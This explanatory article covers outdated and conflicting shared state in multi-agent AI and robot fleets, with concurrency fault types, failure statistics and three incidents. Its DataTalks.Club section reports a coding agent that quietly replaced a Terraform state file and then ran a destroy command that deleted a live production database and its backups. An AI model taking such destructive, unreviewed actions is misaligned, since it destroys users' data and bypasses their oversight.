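# Outdated and Conflicting World Models in Distributed AI Systems, and Planning Safely Under Uncertainty

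## What a shared world model is and how it comes to be wrong

A shared world model is a record that several AI agents keep of their surroundings and act on. In a warehouse, it may be a map of which aisles are free. In a software project, it may be the files and the agents' notes about them. Each agent adds what it finds out, and the others plan from the record, usually without checking it again. This saves a lot of repeated observation, but an agent can reason correctly and still do harm if the world has changed since an entry was written, or if nobody ever checked that the entry was true.

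### Agents, tool calls and memory

*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) describes an agent as a system that chooses actions to accomplish a task. The agent's environment is the world it interacts with. Many current agents are large language models running in a loop. At each step, the model reads the task and its running history, then either calls one of a set of predefined tools or gives its final answer (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, *Industrial ReMEmbR*, 2026). A tool call is a structured request for ordinary software to do something, such as read a file, query a database or send an email.

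The model keeps what it has learned about its task so far in its context window, the text it receives as input each time it generates. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, a system for coordinating agents that work side by side, point out that designers make this context append-only, so each step adds instructions, tool calls or results without revising earlier ones. A tool result in the context is therefore a snapshot of the source at one moment. If one agent reads a setting and another then changes it, the first keeps reasoning from the old value until it reads the setting again or the surrounding software notifies it. Even after a second reading, the old value stays in the context next to the new one.

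Shared state is the records, files, maps or services outside an agent's context that more than one agent reads or changes. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to organize memory in a team of agents. With shared memory, all agents use one pool, such as a document database. They can easily reuse what others have found, but they can also overwrite each other's entries or read outdated ones. With distributed memory, each agent keeps its own store and synchronizes it occasionally, so the stores diverge. Most real systems mix the two.

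The world model state of an agent or a group is everything it currently records as true of its environment, including descriptions of places and files. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one session to the next, also includes lists of open tasks, permissions and stored credentials. A cached credential that still opens a service after its owner meant it to lapse is therefore an outdated fact, and a more dangerous one than most.

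### Two meanings of "world model"

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous". One ambiguity that matters a lot here is whether "world model" means a record of how things are now or a learned predictor of how they change.

Keeping such a record is an old idea in robotics. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a robot planning program whose world model was a set of logical statements about where the robot is, where the objects are, and which spaces are open. The program stored descriptions of what each action changes separately. In *A Real-time World Model for Multi-Robot Teams with High-Latency Communication*, Roth, Vail and Veloso (2003) used the term the same way for soccer-playing robots, and gave each robot an individual world model for its own state and a shared one for the team's state.

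In most recent machine learning, the term means a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) puts it. Researchers disagree about whether such a model serves mainly to understand the world or to forecast it. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) sorts their definitions on this basis, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that understanding should come first. Both kinds of definition describe something a machine has learned from data, which is quite different from a list of dated entries.

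A capable agent probably has both a record and a predictor. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends an earlier mathematical result to show that sufficiently general agents must have learned some representation of their environment, even when they observe only part of it. But a good predictor does not correct a bad record. If the record lists aisle 7 as clear when a pallet is blocking it, the predictor will forecast that a robot can drive through, which would be right if the aisle were clear. The predictor does help the agent judge old entries, since an agent that has learned how quickly aisles fill up has some idea how long to trust a report that one was empty.

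### Stale, contradictory and never observed

An entry is stale when it was correct at the time of observation but no longer matches its source. Nilsson and Fikes's planner assumed that a fact remained true unless an action's description mentioned it, so the program did not have to prove repeatedly that unaffected facts still held. This assumption is sound as long as only the planner's own actions change the world. If a second agent also acts, any entry can become stale without the planner knowing. A new observation would correct the entry, but it is hard to know when one is needed because an old entry usually looks just like a new one. Ding and colleagues note that stale memory can therefore override a fresh observation, and that a summary written months ago can be chosen over newer information simply because the search retrieves it more strongly.

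A contradiction is a pair of entries that cannot both be true of the same moment. "Clear at 9:00" and "blocked at 9:05" are compatible, but an agent that drops the times will mistake an ordinary change for a contradiction. If two robots film the aisle at the same instant and report opposite things, rereading the record won't help, because it returns the same two entries. Someone has to weigh which robot had the better view, which sensor errs more often, and whether one report merely repeats the other. That requires provenance, the record of where a fact came from and which earlier facts it was derived from. Nilsson and Fikes already required a limited form of provenance. A derived statement, such as that one box stands next to another, had to carry the position statements it was derived from, so that the program could drop the conclusion once a box had moved.

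The remaining defect is that agents rely on something nobody has observed. Yammine and colleagues motivate their warehouse system with a hypothetical example. A fleet manager, the software that assigns orders to robots and plans their routes, tracks robots and other connected devices but has no information about a heap of clutter that half blocks an aisle, so it keeps sending robots through. Each robot loses time steering around the heap, and days later an operator notices that tasks ran slowly but has no record of the scene to explain why. This can happen without any malfunction. Refreshing the record would not help, because it already includes everything that has been reported, and no other entry conflicts with it. The system needs a new observation or, if no robot can be spared to make one, a planner that treats the gap as unknown. The gap is easy to miss because a blank on a map looks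 the same whether a robot checked the spot and found it free or no robot has ever been there.

An entry can also be wrong from the start, rather than stale, if a robot misreads its sensor data. In a test on 914 simulated warehouse frames, the labeling method of Yammine and colleagues recognized 73.8% of the frames with traffic ahead and 68.7% of the clear ones. The error becomes apparent when another robot's report contradicts the entry. Until then, the best protection is to avoid trusting the label completely.

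### Reading, generating, writing

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) divides each operation of a language-model agent into three phases, which help explain how an agent can act on a stale fact without noticing. In the read phase, the agent reads the list of currently available tools and the values it needs from shared memory. In the generation phase, the model decides what to write and which tools to call. In the write phase, the results take effect.

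Khan gives a hypothetical example from travel booking. A flight agent reads "trip date = 14 June" and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through a different agent. The flight agent then submits its drafted request and books the flight for 14 June. The traveler has a ticket for the wrong week, even though every component worked as its designers intended.

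Two agents can conflict even when they write to different places. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents, one of which reads a file of helper functions and starts writing a new module that calls one of them. While it is writing, the other agent renames that function. Each agent completes its own task correctly, in its own file, but the program no longer runs.

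Database designers have dealt with interleaved reads and writes for decades and have names for the errors that result. The new difficulty is that the middle phase, between reading and writing, lasts much longer for agents. Lyu and colleagues note that a database transaction takes milliseconds, while an agent's takes seconds to minutes, and whole tasks may run for hours or days. A database transaction is short enough that the database can lock the data it has read, or hold a consistent copy, until it finishes. Khan observes that the values an agent has read are neither locked nor easy to check again during inference. According to Yang and colleagues, inference lasts seconds to minutes while a tool finishes in milliseconds, so other agents can change the environment many times during one decision.

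The ratio does not hold for every tool. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on speeding up agents, reports that waiting for tools takes up most of an agent's running time. Reading a local file is quick, but a request to an outside service can be slow. Whether inference or tools are the bottleneck makes little difference to the age of a fact. While an agent waits a minute for one tool, everything it read earlier gets a minute older, so slow tools widen the gap between reading and acting that slow inference opens. This gap often spans more than one cycle. In the second hour of a session, an agent may still act on a value it read in the first minute.

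### The same structure in a robot fleet

Robots that share a map go through the same cycle. A robot's camera supplies the reading, software turns the images into a map entry and a route, and the robot's driving changes the world for the other robots. The middle phase takes time here too. In the system of Yammine and colleagues, the robot's onboard computer needs 11.76 seconds to encode a single three-second clip for the shared memory. The map service requests new verdicts every 10 seconds, and with 24 robots on one graphics processor, 95% of its updates finish within 20 seconds. A "clear" marking can therefore describe the aisle as it was tens of seconds earlier. The service updates a zone from the robot inside it, so an aisle that no robot has entered lately gets no new verdict.

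Communication adds its own delays. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (VDA, 2026), the German automotive industry association's recommendation for running robots of different makes under one fleet manager, has each robot send its state when certain events occur and at least every 30 seconds. These messages go out on a best-effort basis, so a lost message is not sent again. A robot that loses its connection keeps its orders and continues to the last waypoint the fleet manager released. This rule is sensible because a robot stopped in an aisle would be an obstacle, but nobody can correct the robot's world model while it drives that stretch.

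Sharing information is still useful. In the soccer experiments of Roth and colleagues, a team that used shared information tracked a moving object better than a team that did not, despite slow communication. In *PECMAN* (2026), robots exploring unknown areas report newly discovered structures to a coordinator, which passes the reports on, so each robot can plan through regions its own sensors never scanned. This saves time because the robot does not have to scan those regions itself, but it then depends on observations whose age and quality it can judge only if the messages include them.

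### Versions and probabilities

A version is an identifier that changes whenever a record's content changes. An agent can use it to check whether its copy is current without comparing the whole content. The VDA interface identifies each map by an area name and a version, and it requires a new identifier whenever the content of a set of traffic zones changes. Before accepting an order, a robot must confirm that it has a map for every area named in the order and report a warning if one is missing. This check doesn't detect an old version of the right map, and the fleet manager is responsible for making sure that the correct version is in use.

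Version numbers work best when every change goes through software that can issue a new one, as with a file or a database row. When a pallet slides off a warehouse shelf into aisle 7, no software records the change. The entry "aisle 7 is clear" keeps its version number, and every robot's copy still matches the shared record, but both the copies and the record are wrong.

An agent can attach a probability to each such fact, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the entry is to be true now. A robot that has just driven down the aisle might give "clear" a probability close to 1, and that number should change as the observation ages. These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten entries marked 0.9 turn out to be true. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives the general reason for using probabilities: the true state is usually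 hidden, so an agent needs a belief over the possible states and a way to update it as observations arrive.

As a worked example, a fleet of warehouse robots shares the record "aisle 7 is clear". One robot drove past the aisle and wrote the entry with the time of the observation, and the others plan their routes by it. A clear aisle becomes blocked at a rate of 0.01 per second, or roughly one chance in a hundred each second, and a blocked aisle clears at a rate of 0.05 per second, or roughly one chance in twenty. Both rates stay constant, however long the aisle has been clear or blocked. In real warehouses, traffic bunches up when shifts change and a fallen pallet stays put until someone lifts it, so these rates describe passing vehicles better than clutter. A second robot approaching the aisle has the entry, its age and the two rates, and must decide whether to drive in or take the time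 to check the aisle again first.

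## Three accidents caused by outdated or conflicting state

Outdated or conflicting records played a central part in a cloud outage in 2025, the deletion of a course platform in 2026 and a mid-air collision in 2002. Only the deletion involved an AI agent, but the other two are still instructive because engineers and investigators reconstructed what information each party had at the time, almost second by second for the collision.

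### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and many of its services keep their data in DynamoDB, one of its databases. Programs reach DynamoDB by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates that name into the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, conventional automation software, not AI, emptied the DNS record for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region.

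AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two kinds of program that kept these records up to date. A planner monitored the machines and regularly issued a new plan, which listed the machines that should receive traffic and each one's share. Three enactors applied the plans. They ran independently in separate zones so the others could continue if one failed. Before applying a plan, an enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated the endpoints, the names programs use to reach the service, one at a time.

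That night one enactor had unusual delays and had to keep retrying. Meanwhile, the planner issued many newer plans, and a second enactor picked one up and quickly finished the whole list. The slow enactor then reached the main DynamoDB endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now stale. At the same time, the second enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one, and this removed every address for the endpoint. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

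AWS had made each update a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so two enactors writing at once could not leave an endpoint with a mixture of two plans. But the plans' ages were compared earlier, outside the transaction. A conditional write, in which the storage service compares the ages at the moment of writing, would have rejected the old plan. The clean-up deleted very old plans on the assumption that they were never in use. Checking this just before deleting would probably have left DynamoDB running on an old list of machines instead of having no list at all.

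Engineers traced the fault to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon, partly because another kind of record had gone out of date. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired even though the servers were running normally. EC2 does not start new machines on a server without a lease, so customers received "insufficient capacity" errors. Once DynamoDB was back, EC2 had so many leases to renew that they timed out again before it could finish. Expiring records is a sensible way to avoid trusting them for too long, but here it took healthy servers out of use because the checks had failed everywhere at once.

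*What caused the large AWS outage?* (Gergely, 2025) reports that, outside AWS, the messaging app Signal stopped working and Slack and Zoom had problems. Gergely notes that AWS did not explain why the first enactor slowed down, or whether an enactor had ever fallen so far behind before. AWS switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion of February 2026

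A coding agent deleted DataTalks.Club's platform for online data courses, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) is the owner's account. On the evening of February 26, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, which it uses to determine what to create, change or remove.

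Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without a record of the existing infrastructure, Terraform planned to build all of it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked it to identify and delete only those, using a command-line tool that queries the live AWS account.

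While the agent was deleting duplicates, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the course platform. The agent then said it could not finish the job with the command-line tool. It would run Terraform's destroy command instead, it said, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the live platform's database, network, servers and automated backups.

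The older state file was largely accurate, since the platform it listed did exist, but the belief that the state file listed only duplicates was out of date. The agent's argument for the destroy command was sound for the file that the older one replaced, but acting on it was disastrous with the older file in place. Checking that each listed resource existed would not have helped, because the production database did exist. The missing check was to compare the planned deletions with the list of duplicates. According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the deletions first.

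Grigorev accepts the blame. He had put both websites into one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised keeping them separate. He let the agent run commands without reviewing the plans, had not protected the database against deletion, and had never fully tested whether he could restore a backup. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started the problem, but the missing file alone had produced only unwanted duplicates. The clean-up deleted the real platform because of the later swap.

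Grigorev recovered the data largely by luck. AWS support found a snapshot of the database that he could not see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. He now keeps the state file in shared online storage, keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and automatically restores one every night to check that it works. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands, and he reviews each plan and runs anything destructive himself. Deletion is now a protected action, which may run only after somebody has checked the facts supporting it.

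### The Überlingen collision of 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the sequence of events from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

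Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet under the control of the center in Zurich. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes a control room where several safeguards were not working. One controller was working at two stations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode that did not show visual warnings of impending conflicts. The controller did not know this and nothing on the screen indicated it, so the lack of a warning looked normal to him even when there was a conflict. The main telephone line was off and the backup was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose system had raised the alarm two minutes before the collision, tried to call Zurich but could not get through.

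Each aircraft also carried TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate their first instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The units did not send these instructions to the controller, who could learn of them only from a crew's radio report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
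|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev starts down, and the Boeing follows about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
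| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

When the controller began to speak, the Boeing was flying level, so sending the Tupolev below it was workable, though late. About nine seconds later the Boeing was descending too. The controller saw the Tupolev start down, considered the problem solved and turned to the other station, where the crew of a delayed Airbus was calling. BFU concludes that his instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS would normally have separated the aircraft too if both crews had followed it, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

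The Tupolev crew had to choose between the two instructions. A copilot with no assigned duty on that flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. When the controller repeated the instruction, it seemed to confirm the captain's choice, but it added no independent evidence because it came from the same person, who still knew nothing of the TCAS instructions. The crew's written guidance was also unclear. One passage in the aircraft's manual prohibited maneuvers against TCAS, while others treated air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. TCAS could reverse an instruction when a crew did the opposite, but only under certain conditions, such as a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction, and two aircraft descending together did not meet them.

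The same accident included a smaller example of stale state, involving the telephone. The main line was working again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody told the controller. Karlsruhe called three more times, and he did not answer. BFU considers it very probable that he ignored the ringing because he thought the line was still out of service.

The investigators recommended that pilots give TCAS priority over a controller's conflicting orders, unless following it would be too dangerous. They also recommended that aircraft automatically send TCAS instructions to the ground, so that controllers have current information and do not issue contrary orders.

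### Why stale state is a safety problem

Much of the danger comes from the lack of any visible fault. Programs usually have some way to cope when another program crashes or fails to respond, but a wrong answer that arrives on time does not trigger it. For example, AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data service if it failed to respond. During the outage, the service responded with invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

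Good reasoning does little to protect a system that acts on a false fact. The Boeing crew did what its training required, and the BFU found no fault with its reaction. The slow enactor followed its program. A more capable agent would still have deleted Grigorev's platform, and might have done it faster. People made real mistakes in these accidents, but better execution of the final step would not have helped.

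Deciding what to recheck is also part of reasoning, and a careful agent would have listed what the destroy command was about to remove. Better models may do so more often. But an agent needs some reason to doubt a fact, and a stale record usually gives none, so it is safer to require the check before certain actions, whether or not the agent has doubts.

How much a stale fact matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action it led to. A robot that meets a blocked aisle can turn around. Khan points out that database recovery assumes effects can be reversed, but that assumption fails once an agent has sent an email or a payment. Grigorev got his data back only because AWS still had a copy he did not know about.

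An error in a shared record also reaches everyone who reads it. One blank DNS record cut off every system that used that address. Extra agents add little protection if they all read the same record. AWS ran three enactors so that updates would continue if one failed, but all three worked on the same DNS records, and one was enough to spoil the record. If three agents agree because they read the same note, their agreement is no more evidence than one agent's report.

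### How common such failures are

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often outdated or conflicting state causes failures in multi-agent systems. The figures cited most often in this discussion come from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* examined more than 200 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups, a scheme called MAST. Of the failures it recorded, 41.8% were problems of specification and system design, 36.9% were inter-agent misalignment, and 21.3% were poor checking of the results.

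Yang and colleagues attribute the 36.9% to stale reads and inconsistent state. They argue that such faults are easy to mistake for poor communication. In one of their examples, an agent sends its team a plan, a second agent sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before receiving the correction. In a transcript, the third agent appears to have ignored the second, although it acted properly on the only message it had.

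This can happen, but the types of failure in this category don't support attributing all of it to stale state. The largest type, at about 14% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action, which can happen with only one agent. Others are failing to ask for clarification and drifting from the task. The two types closest to the example, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together account for less than 2%. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from such failures, attributes them to agents not keeping track of what their teammates know and intend. That overlaps with stale state, but an agent can also misjudge a teammate when every record is current.

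Khan takes nearly the opposite view to Yang and colleagues. He says MAST documents failures of thinking and coordination, and that concurrency faults are largely absent from it because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same data. If so, the MAST figures are little help in estimating how often these faults occur in systems where agents do compete.

The 36.9% figure is out of date. *Token Coherence* (2026), a paper on keeping agents' copies of shared documents synchronized, cites a later version of MAST with 1,642 runs, in which inter-agent misalignment falls to 32.3%. The same paper links stale state to a different failure type, loss of conversation history, in which an agent loses part of its context and falls back on an earlier version of a document. This type appeared in only 2.8% of those runs. The dataset therefore suggests that stale state causes about a third of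 failures or very few, depending on which label is used.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the first error in each of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, including some of the MAST recordings. In 71 runs, the first error was in an agent's own knowledge or plan for the task. In only 11 runs, it was in what the agents shared, such as messages, common memory and handoffs, and 10 of those errors arose while setting up the task. This counts against the idea that conflicts over shared data cause most failures, at least in these systems. But most of the runs came from question-answering benchmarks, which give agents little reason to change each other's data.

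More worryingly, in 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response ever removed the false information. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Claude, a language model, did all the labeling, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the result suggests that giving an agent a correction is often not enough to make it change course.

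Direct measurements of stale reads exist only for artificial workloads. Khan ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o and found agents generating from outdated values in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the task. He had designed the two extreme tasks to produce very low and very high rates, so the figures show that the rate depends heavily on the workload but don't estimate how often the fault occurs in practice. He had no recorded case of an agent in a production system acting on a value that changed while the agent was generating. He reproduced a related fault in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, where one update silently overwrote another.

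Ordinary transcripts make the fault hard to see. An agent that acts on an old value looks the same as one that made a bad decision, unless the log also records which version it read and which version was current when it acted. Comparing systems with and without protection avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues cite results from CAID, a system that gives each coding agent its own copy of the project and checks the changes when it merges them. On that task, CAID scored 63.3%, a single agent scored 57.2%, and a team without separate copies did slightly worse than the single agent, at 55.5%. These scores don't show how much of the difference came from stale reads, since separate copies also stop agents from overwriting each other's work.

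## How agents that work at the same time invalidate each other's facts

Overwriting is one of the ways agents running at the same time can spoil each other's work. Khan has cataloged these faults, and so have Yang and colleagues.

### The faults one by one

In a stale read, an agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reads a configuration file and writes a client program for the network addresses listed there. While the first agent is writing, a second agent updates the file for new infrastructure, so the finished program uses the old addresses.

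A lost update happens when two agents start from the same version of a record and each writes back a complete new version. Suppose one agent speeds up a function in a file while another fixes a bug in a different function. Whichever agent saves last overwrites the other's change with the old text. *Aegis OS* (2026), a paper on software for running coding agents, tested this with three agents that each changed a different part of one shared file, and only one of the three changes survived. In a separate test, agents edited the same line of a file, and the lost update went undetected in all ten trials. Khan also observed lost updates in Letta, which lets several agents share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four agents each tried to add a step to a shared plan, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared.

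A correction can arrive after execution has begun. Suppose a planning agent tells a purchasing agent to order 500 boxes, then sends a second message correcting the number to 50. The purchasing agent reads new messages only between steps, so it places the order before it sees the correction. Permissions can also go out of date while an agent is working. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes an agent that reads an approval and prepares a database change while somebody revokes the approval. The change still goes through because the agent's database account still has write access.

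Tools can disappear between planning and use. Suppose a support agent finds a refund tool in the list of available tools and drafts a request to it, but a second agent withdraws the tool before the request goes out. Khan calls this a phantom tool. The support agent will probably get an error message and can try something else. It is worse if somebody has changed what the tool does or which inputs it expects, because the request may then succeed and do the wrong thing.

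An agent can also act on a decision that another agent later withdraws. In an experiment by Khan, a planner wrote a one-line plan for handling a support ticket, an executor acted on it, and a supervisor then decided whether to withdraw the plan. In 200 sessions with each model, the supervisor withdrew no plans with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5% with GPT-4o mini and 44.5% with Llama 3.2. In all 120 sessions with a withdrawal, a system without safeguards left the executor's result in place. This was inevitable, because such a system has no rule for undoing work that depends on a withdrawn plan. The variation in withdrawal rates between models is more informative.

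An agent's actions can take effect in the wrong order even if it requests them in the right one. Khan found this fault in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a model requests several tools in one turn, LangGraph's standard tool runner starts them all at once, and the quickest finishes first. Khan gave models a task with five tools, where the first created a database and the last switched on live traffic. In some runs, traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. A second agent that inferred from the live traffic that the database was ready would have been wrong. GPT-4o mini requested several tools at once in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the actions took effect in the wrong order. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one tool at a time and never had the problem. The tools and their delays were simulated, so the rate for GPT-4o mini would differ with real ones. The conversation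 log lists results in the order of the requests, so a developer can't see the fault by reading it.

Replicas, copies of the same data on different machines, can show different values. Suppose two warehouse robots check aisle 7 at the same moment. One reads the main copy of the map, which has just recorded a pallet there, while the other reads a copy that has not been updated and still shows the aisle as clear. Khan proved that two reads of the main copy at the same version always return the same value, so reading only from the main copy removes this disagreement.

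### The canary trace

Lyu and colleagues recorded a run in which two agents did their jobs correctly but left a fault behind. The agents worked on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes runs each service as a deployment, which it starts from a packaged copy of the program called an image. A faulty update had left three deployments (geo, profile and reservation) on a bad image.

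Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release for geo by reading geo's current image and creating a new deployment, geo-canary, with the same image. A canary is an extra deployment that receives a small share of live traffic, so that a problem affects few users.

| Seconds | Event | Effect on the agents' pictures of the cluster |
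|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update has left geo on the bad image | |
| Before 4.5 | A lists all deployments | A has three deployments to repair |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | B has the bad image as geo's current one, which is true |
| 6.1 | B creates geo-canary with that image | A's list is now out of date, since it lacks the canary |
| 8.2 | A restores the right image on its three deployments | B's reading of geo is now out of date |

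Both agents reported success, but geo-canary was on the bad image. It had no running copies yet, so it triggered no alerts. It would have caused problems only at the next release, when it started receiving users' requests.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently, because every step was correct when the agent took it, but this is probably too strong. A's closing check listed the new canary, and A decided it was outside the incident it had been asked to fix. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. B had less reason to be suspicious, because its task was to copy geo's image and it did so accurately.

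### Serializability

This outcome could not have happened if the agents had taken turns, because the canary would have ended up on the right image in either order. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found four bad deployments and repaired all of them.

A run is serializable if its outcome matches that of running the agents one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues split this into two requirements, and the canary run fails both. Every read must return what the agent would have seen at its place in that order, and every object must end up in the state that order would have produced.

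With two agents, it is easy to try both orders. Ten agents have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so database researchers instead check which agent would have had to go first in each conflict. B read geo's image before A changed it, which puts B before A. A listed the deployments before B added one, which puts A before B. These two constraints form a cycle, so no order satisfies both. A run without a cycle is always serializable. A run with one may occasionally still be serializable, for example if a write leaves the value unchanged, so the test is conservative.

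Serializability prevents only the harm that comes from agents working at the same time. If two tasks would end badly even when the agents took turns, the problem is in the instructions.

Lyu and colleagues had agents work on ten pairs of tasks at the same time without coordination, running each pair ten times. Only 13% of the runs ended in a state that could have resulted from doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order. The tasks in their two benchmarks never compete for the same object, so they had built the second task in each pair by hand to conflict with the first. The 13% therefore indicates how often agents reach a valid result when their tasks conflict, but not how often such conflicts occur.

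### Why separate things to write are not enough

A common precaution is to have agents write to separate things. Claude Code's agent teams, for instance, receive instructions to work on separate sets of files. This prevents agents from overwriting each other, as long as they comply. The agents in the canary trace already worked this way, since A changed three existing deployments and B only created a new one. Problems still arose because each agent read things that the other was about to change.

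*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a simpler example, with a spending limit of 10 credits in 24 hours. Agents have already spent 9 when two of them each request a transfer of one credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's. The policy check for each transfer reads a total of 9 and allows it, so spending reaches 11. If the second check had run after the first transfer, it would have blocked the second. Database researchers call this write skew: two agents write different records that are subject to a shared rule, and each checks the rule before the other writes. Human approval can make the delay between check and transfer much longer, and the total may change several times while a request waits for a reviewer.

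It is also hard to predict what each agent will need to write. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on Django, a web framework. One agent removed an outdated option from a core component, and three others updated the code that used it, each in its own part of the project. Two of the three needed the same test file, and one overwrote the other's edit. The tests still passed because they ran with the wrong setup. One of these two agents also relied, in debugging code that rarely runs, on something the first agent had deleted. That agent had started after the deletion, so the order was right, but the plan had not listed this dependency.

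When Mraz and colleagues ran this job with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, doing the subtasks one at a time produced no errors. Running them in parallel in the planned order was about 40% faster but caused overwrites and broken dependencies. The averages come from five runs of a single coding task, so the exact time saved matters less than the failure of a division of work that looked sensible.

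Dividing the work more finely doesn't solve this. In another test in *Aegis OS*, one agent renamed a function while another made an edit that used the old name. The edits were on different lines, so a line-by-line merge accepted both and produced a program that would not compile. Without a further check, the problem went undetected in all ten trials.

### An exact condition for stale generation

Khan defines one of these faults, stale generation, precisely enough for a program to find it in a log. It occurs when a value that an agent has read changes while the model is generating its output. Khan treats a run as a list of operations. For each one, the log records the agent, the values it read and wrote, and when it did each. He measures time by position in the log, so only the order of events matters.

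A run contains a stale generation if there are two operations *i* and *j*, by different agents, and a record *c* that *i* read and *j* wrote, such that

r(i) < w(j) < w(i)  and  seen(i, c) ≠ new(j, c)

Here r(i) is when *i* read, and w(i) and w(j) are when *i* and *j* wrote. seen(i, c) is the value *i* found in the record, and new(j, c) is the value *j* put there. In words, one agent reads a record, another agent changes it, and the first then writes its own result without having seen the change.

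In the simplest example, an agent reads an empty record at time 0, a second agent fills it at time 1, and the first agent writes to it at time 2. The first agent's reading was accurate at time 0, so a system that guarantees only that readings are accurate at the start of an operation still allows this fault.

In the canary trace, B's operation does not meet the condition, because B read geo's image at 4.5 seconds and created the canary at 6.1, before A changed the image at 8.2. A's operation meets it only if the log treats the list of deployments as a separate record. B changed that list at 6.1 seconds, between A's reading and A's repairs. The run was not serializable, because its outcome matches no serial order, yet a log that tracked only the individual deployments would contain no stale generation.

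### What the assumption of fixed outputs limits

Khan assumes that a model always produces the same output from the same input. Language model output is normally partly random, so a log cannot show what an agent would have written if it had seen the new value, and it might have written the same thing. A log can show that the value changed during generation, but concluding that the old value affected the result requires this assumption or a separate measurement. The assumption fits best where software records each model output and reuses it after a crash instead of calling the model again.

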